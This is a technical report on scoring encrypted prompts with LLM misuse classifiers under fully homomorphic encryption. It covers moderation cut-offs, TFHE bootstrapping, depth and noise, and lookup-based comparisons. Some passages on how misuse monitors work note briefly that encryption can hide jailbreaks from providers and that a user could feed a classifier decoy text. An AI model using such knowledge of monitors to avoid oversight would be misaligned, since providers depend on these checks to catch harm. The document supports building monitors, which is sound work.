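# Running misuse classifiers on encrypted prompts with fully homomorphic encryption

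## Misuse scores, cut-offs and computing on encrypted text

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer carry out any calculation on data it cannot read. The data go in as ciphertexts, the unreadable form that encryption produces, and the result comes out as another ciphertext, which only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run misuse classifiers on users' prompts. A misuse classifier is a model that scores how likely it is that someone is using the service to do harm. In principle, a server could use FHE to calculate this score from an encrypted prompt, so a provider could watch for misuse without reading what its users write.

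### From a prompt to an action

A misuse monitor uses a classifier to turn a text into a score, then applies a rule to turn the score into a decision. The rule may compare the score with a cut-off, the value a score must reach before the provider acts, and produce a single bit, the flag. Or it may sort the score into one of several buckets, such as low, medium, high and severe, with the provider treating all scores in a bucket alike. After the decision, the provider may block the answer, send a warning, pass the conversation to a human reviewer or just keep a record.

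*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of misuse detection on encrypted prompts, distinguishes classifiers that examine the prompt from those that examine the model's internal signals while it runs and those that examine the finished answer.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that developers can call on any text or image, uses scores and cut-offs. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the model returns a score for each of thirteen categories of harm, from harassment to instructions for self-harm. Each score lies between 0 and 1 and expresses the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. Each category also has a true-or-false flag, and there is one overall flag. In OpenAI's worked example, a frame from a war film, violence scores 0.86 and is flagged, while graphic violence scores 0.38 and is not. The cut-off for violence is therefore at or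 below 0.86, and the one for graphic violence is above 0.38. OpenAI lets developers decide how to act on the results, but advises them to treat the scores as signals for a policy and not as an automatic block. It also notes that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses something harmful. Developers who set their own cut-offs may have to recalibrate them over time because OpenAI keeps upgrading the model.

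Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety grades text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a whole-number severity scale from 0 to 7, according to Microsoft's *Harm categories*. Customers can ask for a coarser scale that merges each pair of neighbouring levels into the lower one, leaving 0, 2, 4 and 6. Microsoft's filter for language models on its cloud uses four named levels (safe, low, medium and high). Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives medium as the default cut-off for both prompts and answers, which means the filter blocks medium and high. Customers can move the cut-off to low or high, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off or have it annotate without blocking.

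Microsoft's score measures how severe the consequences of showing the text would be, while OpenAI's measures the model's confidence. This difference hardly affects the arithmetic that follows the classifier, since both cases involve a number and a rule for acting on it.

Besides flagging individual texts, Microsoft looks for patterns across a customer's prompts and answers: how often its classifiers find harmful content, how severe that content is, and whether repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get a model past its safety training) suggest intent. It uses these patterns to give the customer a further score. Microsoft may then have another AI model re-read the flagged text, and an authorised employee may read it if the automated review's confidence is too low. The customer gets an email, usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem, and can lose access if the abuse continues.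 Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a similar mix of automated systems and human review. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, prompted or specially trained for the task, so a misuse classifier can be as big as a full language model. Both companies' review steps require a person or program to be able to read the text.

### What moving a cut-off does

Two measures of a monitor's performance are its true positive rate, the share of misuse it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless text it flags. The scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap. For example, a chemistry student's blunt question can score higher than a poisoner's carefully worded request. Lowering the cut-off therefore flags more misuse but also more harmless text. The table shows this for an invented classifier and 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are misuse.

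| Cut-off | Misuse flagged (true positive rate) | Harmless prompts flagged (false positive rate) | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 97 of 100 (97%) | 792 of 9,900 (8%) | 11% |
| 0.5 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 198 of 9,900 (2%) | 31% |
| 0.7 | 75 of 100 (75%) | 50 of 9,900 (0.5%) | 60% |
| 0.9 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 5 of 9,900 (0.05%) | 89% |

Harmless prompts outnumber misuse by 99 to 1 here, so even a false positive rate of 2% produces more wrong flags than right ones. The sensible cut-off depends on what happens after a prompt is flagged. A provider that bans accounts automatically would want a cut-off of about 0.9, while one that only sends flagged prompts to another model for a second look can accept 0.3.

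Providers change their cut-offs, sometimes for individual users. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced safety filters", which make its detection models more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules. Anthropic lifts these filters after a period with few or no violations. It also acknowledges that its filters produce both false positives and false negatives.

Some classifiers offer a better trade-off between precision and recall than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) measures this by the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of flags that are right against the true positive rate across all possible cut-offs. A perfect classifier scores 1. In September 2024 tests on text, OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. A classifier that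 runs on encrypted text can at best match the same classifier on readable text, and it may do worse if its designers have to round its numbers or simplify its functions to suit the encryption.

### Computing on data the server cannot read

The basic FHE exchange is between a client, such as a program on the user's laptop, and a server. *What is TFHE-rs?*, the introduction to an open-source FHE library made by the company Zama, describes the procedure. The client makes a secret key, which encrypts and decrypts, and evaluation keys, which Zama also calls the server key. It keeps the secret key and sends the evaluation keys to the server. The evaluation keys allow calculation on ciphertexts but not decryption, so the client could publish them. The client then encrypts its data and sends the ciphertexts to the server, which uses the evaluation keys to compute on them and returns an encrypted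 result for the client to decrypt. If Enc(x) is the encryption of x and f is the function the server computes, the server goes from Enc(x) to Enc(f(x)) and never handles x or f(x) in readable form.

Zama's *tfhe 1.7.0* documentation includes a small worked example in which the client encrypts the numbers 1344, 5 and 7. The server multiplies 1344 by 5 to get 6720, shifts that five binary places to the right (which divides it by 32) to get 210, takes the smaller of 210 and 7, and keeps the last binary digit of the answer, which is 1. The server's operator sees none of these numbers and does not learn which of the two compared numbers was smaller.

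A misuse classifier can be run in the same way. The server receives an encrypted prompt, computes an encrypted score and compares it with the cut-off. This produces an encrypted flag, a 0 or a 1 that looks like random data to the provider. The provider knows the classifier and the cut-off but cannot read the flag, which normally only the user can decrypt.

A large part of FHE's appeal to companies is that the classifier can stay on the server. In their survey *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that providers are as unwilling to hand over their models as users are to hand over their data. They compare FHE with secure multi-party computation, in which the client and server run the model together and exchange data layer by layer. With FHE, the client sends one encrypted input and receives one encrypted output, which takes much less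 communication but much more computing.

Much of that computing goes toward controlling noise, the small random error that FHE schemes add to every ciphertext to help hide the data. Calculations make the noise grow, and once it is too large, decryption gives a wrong answer. Bootstrapping reduces the noise without decrypting anything, so a calculation can run for as long as needed. TFHE and CKKS, the two schemes that matter most for encrypted scoring, both have bootstrapping, but they use it differently and store data differently.

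TFHE, short for fully homomorphic encryption over the torus, comes from Chillotti and colleagues. The *Hitchhiker's Guide to the TFHE Scheme* calls it the state of the art among general-purpose schemes. It does exact arithmetic on small whole numbers. Zama's library handles pieces of up to 8 bits, enough for 256 different values, and builds larger integers from them. TFHE's distinguishing feature is that its bootstrapping reduces noise and evaluates a function in one step, as Gardrat, Leroy and colleagues explain in *Let's Talk How TFHE Became Practical*. The function can be any table, and bootstrapping replaces the encrypted value with the table's entry for it, still encrypted. This is called programmable bootstrapping or, more plainly, encrypted lookup. Microsoft's merging of eight severity levels into four is a table with eight rows. A cut-off of 4 on the same scale is a table of four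 zeros followed by four ones. A TFHE ciphertext holds only one value, which makes the scheme far less efficient than its competitors on large amounts of data, as Zeng and colleagues note.

CKKS, named after the initials of its four inventors, is built for large amounts of data. One ciphertext holds up to N/2 numbers, where N is a size setting of the scheme, and a single addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once. A common choice of N is 65,536, which gives 32,768 numbers. The numbers can have fractions, and the results are approximate because a little noise remains after decryption. Neural networks consist mostly of additions and multiplications and tolerate small errors, so CKKS is the usual choice for running them under FHE. But each multiplication typically uses up one of a limited number of levels, and when none are left the server has to bootstrap, which takes substantial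 computation. CKKS also has no comparison operation. To apply a cut-off, Min and colleagues replace the sharp step from 0 to 1 with a polynomial approximation, which is least accurate for scores right next to the cut-off.

This leaves an awkward split. CKKS suits the classifier and struggles with the cut-off, while TFHE suits the cut-off and struggles with the classifier.

### When encrypted scoring is worth anything

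An ordinary AI service gains nothing from running misuse classifiers on encrypted prompts. Microsoft, for example, checks prompts and answers for harmful content in real time, on a service that already processes the same text to produce the answer. If the model processes the prompt in readable form, encrypting a second copy for the classifier hides nothing from the provider. Customers who mainly worry about Microsoft's staff reading their prompts can more simply apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which leaves out human review, though only some qualify. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without that review.

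When the model itself runs on encrypted prompts, the provider can only score encrypted text for misuse. Such models are no longer confined to research papers. The company Belfort opened a public preview of an encrypted chatbot on 30 November 2026, as De Poorter (2026) announced in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*. Min and colleagues point out that the encryption that protects an honest user also hides a jailbreak, so a harmful answer can go back to the client without the provider ever finding out, and a classifier built for readable text has no usable input. They ran three existing misuse detectors on encrypted data and got decisions close to those of the readable-text versions, so encrypted scoring is possible in some form. They used CKKS throughout, which leaves open whether TFHE could do the same.

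Secure hardware is a less convincing case for FHE. Secure hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor that handles readable text while hiding it from whoever operates the machine. A provider that runs its model there can't see the prompts, but it can run the classifier there too, on readable text and at ordinary speed. FHE adds something only if the classifier has to run outside the protected area or if users don't trust the hardware.

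Models can also run on the user's own device. Apple prefers to process data on the device where it can, and it already uses homomorphic encryption to let devices look things up on its servers privately. The blog post *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) links AI assistants on phones, which now process people's private messages, with the European debate over laws that would make machine-learning systems scan those messages. It predicts that the two will converge.

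A provider could detect misuse on a phone by shipping the classifier along with the model, but anyone could then take the classifier apart or try wordings against it until one gets through. With FHE, the classifier can stay on the provider's server and run on encrypted text that the phone sends. This only works if the phone sends the real text, and nothing in the basic exchange stops a user who controls the device from encrypting a harmless sentence instead or sending nothing. If the model also runs on the server under encryption, sending the classifier different text no longer works, because the classifier can run on the same ciphertext that the model answers.

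The most ordinary setting is probably delegation, where one company has another do the scoring. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises businesses that build on Claude to run a moderation service over all their users' prompts before sending them on. If an outside firm runs that service, the firm receives every prompt. In *Privacy-Preserving Text Inference for Health-Misinformation Classification and Semantic Retrieval*, Kaur, Cachet and colleagues (2026) built a system for a similar situation, in which people submit text that may contain confidential medical details and an organisation's server classifies it under CKKS without decrypting it. Delegation also has an advantage over the other settings because the business that encrypts the prompts holds the secret key and also wants the flag, so it can decrypt the flag and act on it.

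Whether TFHE can do the scoring in these settings comes down to four questions:

- Can the calculation be deep enough? Depth is the number of operations that have to follow one another, as opposed to the total number. A language model used as a classifier passes its data through many layers in sequence, and noise builds up along the way.
- Can the server compare an encrypted score with a cut-off, or sort it into buckets? A lookup table does this easily for a score between 0 and 7. A score like OpenAI's, which comes with more than a dozen decimal places, needs either rounding or more work.
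- Can the server compute the score in the first place at a bearable cost? The comparison happens once per score, while the classifier may need billions of multiplications to arrive at that score.
- Who can read the answer? A flag that only the suspect can decrypt is of little use to a provider, and a provider that held the secret key could decrypt the prompt as easily as the flag.

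## Whether circuit depth limits TFHE

A language model's dozens of layers don't make an encrypted prompt's score unreadable under TFHE, because an encrypted lookup resets the noise each time. In early FHE systems, noise would have made the score unreadable well before the last layer. *Programmable Bootstrapping Enables Efficient Homomorphic Inference of Deep Neural Networks* (Chillotti, Joye and Paillier, 2020) reports that CryptoNets, the first attempt to run a neural network under FHE, managed five layers on images of handwritten digits.

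### How noise builds up

TFHE's security rests on the learning-with-errors problem, which is to recover a secret from many equations that are each slightly wrong. The secret key is a list of n bits, s = (s₁, …, sₙ). To encrypt a message m, the client picks n random numbers, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and computes

b = a·s + Δm + e (mod q).

Here a·s is the sum of the numbers in a whose key bit is 1, and e is the noise. The factor Δ spaces the possible messages apart to leave room for the noise, and "mod q" means that numbers wrap around at q, like hours on a clock. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). The key holder subtracts a·s from b, which leaves Δm + e, and rounds to the nearest multiple of Δ. The value b looks random to anyone else. Without the noise, an attacker who knew the messages behind a few hundred ciphertexts could find the key by solving linear equations.

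*SoK* (Joye, 2022), a step-by-step account of TFHE, gives n = 630 and q = 2³² or 2⁶⁴ as typical values. At the larger q, one encrypted small number takes up about 5 kilobytes. Joye also describes a toy version with q = 64 and four messages, 0 to 3, so Δ = 16. The messages sit at 0, 16, 32 and 48 on the clock, and decryption works as long as the noise stays between −7 and 7.

Suppose the key is (1, 0, 1), and the client encrypts the message 1 with a = (5, 40, 22) and noise 2. Then a·s = 5 + 22 = 27, and b = 27 + 16 + 2 = 45. To decrypt, the client computes 45 − 27 = 18. The nearest multiple of 16 is 16, so the message is 1.

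The server can add two ciphertexts entry by entry, and it can multiply every entry of a ciphertext by a known whole number. Both operations act on the noise as well as the message. In the table, X is the ciphertext just described, Y encrypts 1 with noise 3, and Z encrypts 0 with noise 3.

| Server's calculation | b − a·s | Noise | Decrypted result | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
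| X | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 37 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3X | 54 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3X + Z | 57 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

Adding Z, an encryption of zero, should not change the result, but it raises the noise to 9. The noisy value, 57, is closer to 64 (which wraps around to 0) than to the correct value, 48, so the client gets 0 with no sign of an error. A neuron with two inputs and weights 3 and 1 computes the same sum, 3X + Z, so a neural network runs into this problem straight away.

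### Levelled and bootstrapped schemes

One solution is a levelled scheme, in which the designer works out how much noise a calculation will produce and picks parameters big enough to absorb it. In the full *TFHE* paper, Chillotti, Gama and colleagues distinguish levelled schemes, which have suitable parameters for each function, from fully homomorphic schemes, in which a single set of parameters works for every function. Multiplying ciphertexts by each other uses up most of a levelled scheme's noise budget. CryptoNets replaced its network's usual activation function (the non-linear step after each weighted sum) with squaring, which needs only one multiplication. A deeper network needs a bigger budget and therefore bigger parameters, which slow down every operation.

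The other solution is bootstrapping, which Craig Gentry introduced in 2009. The server runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This gives a fresh encryption of the same message. Decryption rounds away the old noise, leaving only the noise that the procedure itself adds.

Decryption subtracts a·s from b and rounds the result. The subtraction is easy to do under encryption because it consists of additions. Rounding is harder, so TFHE does it with a table.

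### Inside an encrypted lookup

The table has N slots, numbered from 0, with N usually between 1,024 and 4,096. The server fills it so that each answer takes up a run of neighbouring slots. For the toy ciphertext X, suppose N = 16 and slots 4 to 11 all hold the answer for message 1. The lookup has four steps.

1. Switch the modulus. The table can turn through 2N positions, far fewer than q, so the server rescales every number in the ciphertext to the range from 0 to 2N − 1 and rounds it. In the toy, this halves everything: (5, 40, 22) and 45 become (3, 20, 11) and 23. The position they encode is 23 − 3 − 11 = 9, half of the earlier 18. The rounding in this step adds a small error of its own, called drift.
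2. Rotate the table. The server turns the table left by 23 slots. It then goes through the key bits one at a time, and the table should turn right by 3, stay put for the 20 (where the key bit is 0) and turn right by 11. The server has these key bits only in encrypted form. So for each bit it takes the difference between the turned and unturned tables, multiplies that by the encrypted bit and adds the unturned table. The outcome is one table or the other, and the server can't tell which. At the end, slot 9 is at the front.
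3. Extract one entry. The rotated table is a single large ciphertext that holds N values. The server copies out the numbers that make up an encryption of the front value. This takes no arithmetic and adds no noise.
4. Switch the key. The extracted ciphertext belongs to a longer key than the original, 1,024 bits against 630 with Joye's typical parameters. The server uses a further set of evaluation keys to convert it back, which is cheap but adds a little noise.

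Slots 8 and 10 hold the same answer as slot 9, so slightly more or less noise in X would not have changed the result. If each answer is just the message, the lookup only refreshes the ciphertext. Applying a cut-off or any other table instead takes no extra computation.

The table has N slots for 2N positions, so its answers cannot all be chosen freely. Once the rotation passes N slots, the entries come back with their signs reversed. *Leuvenshtein* (Legiest, D'Anvers and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for comparing encrypted strings, describes the usual remedy of keeping the top bit of every message at zero. In the toy example, only messages 0 and 1 could then have freely chosen answers.

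The rotation also keeps the output noise fixed. Chillotti, Gama and colleagues prove that when the server selects between two tables, the noise in the result is at most that of the noisier table plus a small amount from the encrypted key bit. The table starts with no noise, so after 630 selections it has picked up at most 630 of these small amounts, however noisy the incoming ciphertext was.

Rotation takes about 96% of the running time, according to Yang, Fayza and colleagues (2026) in *PHAT*, a design for a light-based TFHE chip. Some implementations switch the key before the rotation instead of after it. Ma, Xu and Wills (2025) prefer this order in *A Scalable Architecture for Efficient Multi-bit Fully Homomorphic Encryption* because several lookups on the same value can then share the key switching. This order also keeps the noise from key switching out of the lookup's output.

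### From logic gates to neural networks

Refreshing at every step was impractical while each refresh, called bootstrapping, took minutes. The latest implementation took about six minutes when Ducas and Micciancio's *FHEW* presented TFHE's forerunner in 2015. Their scheme could compute a simple operation on bits and refresh the result in about half a second on a personal computer.

Ilaria Chillotti, Nicolas Gama, Mariya Georgieva and Malika Izabachène introduced TFHE the following year in *Faster fully homomorphic encryption*. They noticed that FHEW's bootstrapping needed only a simpler kind of multiplication, which selects between tables in the rotation step. Using it brought the bootstrapping time below 0.1 seconds and cut the bootstrapping key from 1 gigabyte to 24 megabytes. Their open-source code, the *Fast Fully Homomorphic Encryption Library over the Torus*, came out as a proof of concept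 in August 2016 and as version 1.0 in May 2017. The full 2020 paper, which merges the 2016 paper with a 2017 sequel, reports a bootstrapping time of 13 milliseconds on a single core and a 16-megabyte key.

These timings are for logic gates on single bits, and a neural network built from gates needs a huge number of them. Chillotti, Joye and Paillier adapted the method to whole numbers and arbitrary tables in a paper circulated in October 2020 and published in 2021. Earlier work had evaluated an activation function during bootstrapping, but only for networks whose signals are −1 or 1. The new version does not require retraining the network. The server computes a neuron's weighted sum with ordinary additions and multiplications by known weights, then applies the activation function with one table lookup.

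### Depth as waiting time

An encrypted lookup produces the same amount of noise whether it is the tenth in a chain or the ten-thousandth. If the parameters can handle one weighted sum followed by one lookup, the server can repeat that pair for as many layers as the network has. The parameters have to allow for the noisiest stretch between two lookups, but the number of stretches hardly matters. This is why Yang and colleagues can describe TFHE as supporting unlimited depth.

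To test whether circuit depth limits TFHE, Chillotti, Joye and Paillier ran networks with 20, 50 and 100 layers that recognise handwritten digits. They used the same encryption parameters for all three, at the standard 128-bit security level.

| Layers | Time on a 6-core PC | Time on a server with 96 virtual processors | Accuracy without encryption | Accuracy with encryption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
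| 20 | 116 s | 18 s | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 234 s | 38 s | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| 100 | 482 s | 69 s | 95.2% | 90.5% |

Five times as many layers took about four times as long, so greater depth increased the running time. Accuracy also dropped at 100 layers. A lookup removes noise, but if the noise has already pushed a value into the neighbouring run of slots, the lookup returns a clean encryption of the wrong answer, which every later layer then uses. Small errors of this kind probably added up over 100 layers. Larger parameters help. In a separate test at a lower security level, doubling the table's length raised the 100-layer network's accuracy from 80.0% to 91.9%.

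Digit recognition is far easier than classifying a prompt, but Ma and colleagues have since demonstrated encrypted inference with GPT-2, an early language model, on their own chip design. A misuse classifier is therefore not too deep for TFHE in principle.

The waiting time is harder to get rid of. The server can run the lookups within a layer in parallel, but each layer has to wait for the results of the one before it. If one lookup takes time t, a chain of D lookups takes at least D × t, however many machines the provider buys. A lookup on a 4-bit message now takes just under a millisecond on graphics processors, according to Zama's *Bootstrapping TFHE ciphertexts in less than one millisecond*, so a chain of 1,000 would take about a second. The rotation inside each lookup is also sequential, because each selection works on the table that the previous one produced.

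More machines therefore let a provider score more prompts at once, but beyond a certain point only a faster lookup delivers any single score sooner. Yang and colleagues expect their light-based chip to run a lookup 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast as the best earlier custom design. The delay matters most for a monitor that has to block an answer before the user sees it, and much less for one that looks for patterns of abuse afterwards.

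### How much fits between two lookups

TFHE limits how much the server can do within a layer, but not the number of layers. *Efficient Encrypted Computation in Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks with TFHE* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for an encrypted weighted sum to be correct: the total must stay within the range of messages a ciphertext can hold, and the accumulated noise must stay within bounds.

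Sums can quickly exceed the available range. By default, Zama's library stores numbers in blocks with 2 bits for the message and 2 for carries, so each block can hold values from 0 to 15. A fresh block holds at most 3, so the server can safely add five fresh blocks, but adding a sixth may cause an overflow. A neuron in a language model typically adds up hundreds or thousands of terms.

Noise grows more slowly than the toy example suggests, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. If the inputs are equally noisy and independent, the variance of the noise grows with the sum of the squared weights. A sum of 1,000 inputs with weights of 1 or −1 therefore has about 32 (the square root of 1,000) times the typical noise of one input. With weights of 8 or −8, it has about 253 times as much, though the factor would be 8,000 if all the errors added up in the same direction. Designers rely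 on the average case, which assumes that the errors are independent, and Chillotti, Gama and colleagues checked this assumption by experiment.

A provider can make room in several ways, all of which cost something:

- It can use ciphertexts that hold more bits. With typical parameters, Joye puts the limit for a single lookup at 6 or 7 bits, and wider lookups are slower.
- It can round the classifier's weights to small whole numbers, which reduces both the noise and the range but may make the scores less accurate.
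- It can split a long sum into parts and refresh each part with a lookup before adding them together. This works for sums of any length, but the extra lookups make the chain longer.

So a very wide layer can end up adding depth, and with it waiting time.

### The chance of a wrong lookup

Noise is random, so it always has a small chance of exceeding the limit and making a lookup return the wrong entry. Designers choose the parameters to keep this failure probability below a target. If each lookup fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k lookups is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, or approximately k × p when that product is small. The table gives this chance for a billion lookups.

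| Failure probability per lookup | Chance of at least one failure in a billion lookups |
| --- | --- |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100 |
| 2⁻⁶⁴ | about 1 in 18 billion |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, or 2⁻⁹⁸ |

Suppose that scoring a prompt takes a billion lookups and that a provider scores a million prompts a day. At a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ per lookup, about 900 prompts a day would contain a failed lookup. Many of these failures would do little harm, since one slightly wrong signal among millions rarely changes a score much, but a failure in the final comparison could change whether the prompt is flagged. Even if every failure did so, the error rate would be 0.09%. Ordinary classifiers can easily have false positive rates of 1% or 2%, so 2⁻⁴⁰ would be good enough for detecting misuse.

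The reason to aim for a lower failure probability is that failures leak information about the secret key when an attacker may see decrypted results, as Ballandras (2026) explains in *Failure Probability in FHE Measured with Rare Event Simulation*. In 2024, the default in Zama's library was 2⁻⁴⁰. Version 1.0 lowered it to 2⁻¹²⁸ for ordinary processors, with no loss of performance according to Zama. For graphics processors, Zama's *Security and cryptography* still gave 2⁻⁶⁴ in 2025. In general, though, a stricter target can require much larger parameters, as Bernard, Joye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*.

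Because the noise follows a bell curve, the limit has to be about 7.1 standard deviations from the centre for a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, and about 13.1 for 2⁻¹²⁸. With the same spacing between messages, the stricter target allows less than a third of the noise variance, which leaves less room for long sums.

Observing a single failure at a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ would take more than 10³⁸ lookups on average, so the figure can't be checked by direct testing. Ballandras, Orfila and Tap (2026) used importance splitting, which estimates the probability of a very rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare ones. They found that the usual bell-curve model is conservative, so the true failure probability should be no higher than the model predicts. The result still depends on the hardware. Optalysys, which is building a TFHE accelerator, found that the conversion steps before and after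 its chip add noise, which it had to include when choosing parameters for a 2⁻¹²⁸ target.

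## The cost of comparing an encrypted score with a cut-off

Once the classifier has produced an encrypted score, the server must apply the cut-off. Suppose the score is a whole number from 0 to 15, which fits in one 4-bit ciphertext, and the provider wants to act on scores of 11 or higher. The server fills a 16-row table with zeros in rows 0 to 10 and ones in rows 11 to 15. One encrypted lookup in this table turns the score into an encrypted flag.

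Sorting a score into buckets works the same way, except that the table has several steps instead of one. For example, rows 0 to 5 could hold 0 (low), rows 6 to 10 hold 1 (medium), rows 11 to 13 hold 2 (high) and rows 14 and 15 hold 3 (severe). This also takes one lookup, however many buckets there are.

The server stores the table unencrypted and never sends it to the user. The provider can therefore adjust a cut-off, or use a stricter table for people who repeatedly break its rules, without changing anything on the user's side.

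### The negated half

*FDFB* (Kluczniak and Schild, 2021) gives the sign reversal after N slots as F(x + N) = −F(x). If a score can land in any of the 2N slots, the second half of the lookup table must be the negative of the first half.

A single cut-off exactly halfway round the clock meets this condition. The server puts −½ in the first half, gets +½ in the second half automatically, and adds ½ to the result, which gives 0 below the cut-off and 1 above it. This is the sign function, scaled and shifted. In *Large-Precision Homomorphic Sign Evaluation using FHEW/TFHE Bootstrapping*, Liu, Micciancio and Polyakov describe computing a sign by bootstrapping as the conventional way to compare two encrypted numbers.

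The same trick doesn't work for four equal buckets, because they don't meet the condition. If the server puts −1½ and −½ in the first half of the lookup table, the second half holds 1½ and ½. Adding 1½ to every entry then gives 0, 1, 3, 2, which swaps "high" and "severe".

This constraint is easy to overlook. Lu and colleagues proposed using such lookups alongside approximate arithmetic and claimed that their method could handle any function. Kluczniak and Schild report that this claim is invalid because Lu and colleagues counted N positions instead of 2N.

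Keeping the top bit of every score at zero avoids the problem. This padding bit leaves half the clock unused, so a 4-bit score needs a clock with 32 positions but uses only 16 of them.

Subtraction can break this arrangement. If the server subtracts an encrypted 11 from a score of 9, the result is −2, which is 30 modulo 32. The padding bit is now 1, and the lookup returns the negative of the entry for 14, as Legiest and colleagues explain for the general case. If the server knows the cut-off, it can avoid the subtraction by building the cut-off into the table. Raw classifier scores can also be negative, but the server can first add a constant to them with almost no extra computation.

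Kluczniak and Schild's solution is full-domain bootstrapping, which doesn't need the padding bit. The server prepares two tables, one for each half of the clock. The first bootstrapping produces an encrypted bit that indicates which half the score is in. The server uses this bit to select the right table without learning which one it selected, and a second bootstrapping applies the table. *OFHE* (2024), a design for an optical TFHE chip, describes the method as two bootstrappings in a chain, so it roughly doubles the waiting time. The range of a monitor's scores is known in advance, so the padding bit is probably the better choice for a monitor.

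### Why wide scores are expensive

Each extra bit in a value doubles the number of rows in the lookup table, and each row needs enough consecutive slots to keep noise from shifting a lookup into another row. Optalysys gives example parameters for 4-bit values with 2,048 slots and 837 key bits. Each of the 16 rows gets 128 slots, so a lookup still returns the right row if noise moves the position by fewer than 64 slots.

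Some of that movement comes from drift, the rounding error inside the lookup. The server rounds 837 numbers, each by up to half a slot, and on average about half of them count because the others are multiplied by a key bit of 0. The errors partly cancel, so the total is typically √(837/24), or about 6 slots. This is harmless for a 4-bit score, which has 128 slots per row. An 8-bit score has 256 rows, which leaves 8 slots per row, or 4 in each direction. Drift alone would make the lookup return a neighbouring row about half the time. Giving each row 128 slots would take a table of 32,768 slots, and the server has to process the whole table at every step of the rotation.

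Zama's *Benchmarks*, from version 0.6 of its library TFHE-rs, shows what this costs on a large server processor.

| Width of the value | Time for one lookup |
| --- | --- |
| 2 bits | 6.4 ms |
| 4 bits | 12.9 ms |
| 6 bits | 104 ms |
| 8 bits | 489 ms |

Going from 4 to 8 bits multiplies the time by 38, or by about 2.5 for each added bit. In *Large-Plaintext Functional Bootstrapping in FHE with Small Bootstrapping Keys* (2023), an older implementation of ordinary TFHE bootstrapping performed much worse, taking more than 10 seconds at 7 bits on one computer and stopping without a result at 8. The paper's proposed alternative reached 11 bits on the same computer but took 42 seconds.

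### An 8-bit score with three cut-offs

For example, cut-offs at 100, 180 and 230 divide scores from 0 to 255 into four buckets: low (0–99), medium (100–179), high (180–229) and severe (230–255).

With one wide lookup, the server needs a table of 100 zeros, 80 ones, 50 twos and 26 threes. The lookup takes a single round, which lasts 489 ms at the speed in the table above.

The alternative is to split the score. Zama's library stores an 8-bit number as four 2-bit blocks, which are its digits in base 4. A score of 182 has the digits 2, 3, 1 and 2, since 182 = 2 × 64 + 3 × 16 + 1 × 4 + 2. The server packs the digits in pairs by multiplying the left digit of each pair by 4 and adding the right one. This gives a high half H = 11 and a low half L = 6, each between 0 and 15, and the score is 16H + L. Packing needs no lookup, but it uses the carry space and increases the noise, and the parameters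 have to allow for both.

The server splits the cut-offs in the same way, in readable form.

| Cut-off | Its high half | Its low half | The score reaches it if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6 | 4 | H > 6, or H = 6 and L ≥ 4 |
| 180 | 11 | 4 | H > 11, or H = 11 and L ≥ 4 |
| 230 | 14 | 6 | H > 14, or H = 14 and L ≥ 6 |

To test a score against 180, the server proceeds in two rounds:

1. It looks up H in a table that gives 0 below 11, 1 at 11 and 2 above 11. At the same time it looks up L in a table that gives 0 below 4 and 1 from 4 upwards.
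2. It adds the two results and looks up the sum in a table that gives 0 for sums of 0 or 1 and 1 for sums of 2 or 3.

For a score of 182, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the flag is 1. For 179, H is still 11 but L is 3, so the sum is 1 and the flag is 0. A score of 175 has H = 10 and L = 15, which also gives a sum of 1 and a flag of 0. Comparing a score with one cut-off takes three lookups in two rounds.

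Testing all three cut-offs separately would take nine lookups, or eight if the server runs the lookup on L only once for 100 and 180, which need the same table. The tests can run in parallel, so the number of rounds stays at two. Adding the three flags gives the bucket.

There is a cheaper way. The server can do the whole bucket assignment with three lookups if it chooses the table entries well.

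| Value of H | 0–5 | 6 | 7–10 | 11 | 12–13 | 14 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table entry | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

| Value of L | 0–3 | 4–5 | 6–15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table entry | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The sum of the two entries lies between 0 and 11. One more lookup turns sums of 0–2 into low, 3–5 into medium, 6–8 into high and 9–11 into severe. A score of 229 gives 7 + 1 = 8, which is high, and 230 gives 7 + 2 = 9, which is severe. The other boundaries are also correct. With many more cut-offs, there would be more possible sums than the 16 values a packed block can hold, and the server would need extra lookups.

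This shortcut depends on the table being a staircase. H alone determines the bucket unless H is 6, 11 or 14, when L matters too. An arbitrary 256-row table has no such structure. *Designing a General-Purpose 8-bit (T)FHE Processor Abstraction* (Trama, Boudguiga and colleagues, 2025) handles arbitrary 8-bit tables with variants of a tree-based method. The basic version splits the table into 16 smaller ones, looks up L in each, assembles the 16 encrypted results into a new table and looks up H in that, for a total of 17 lookups.

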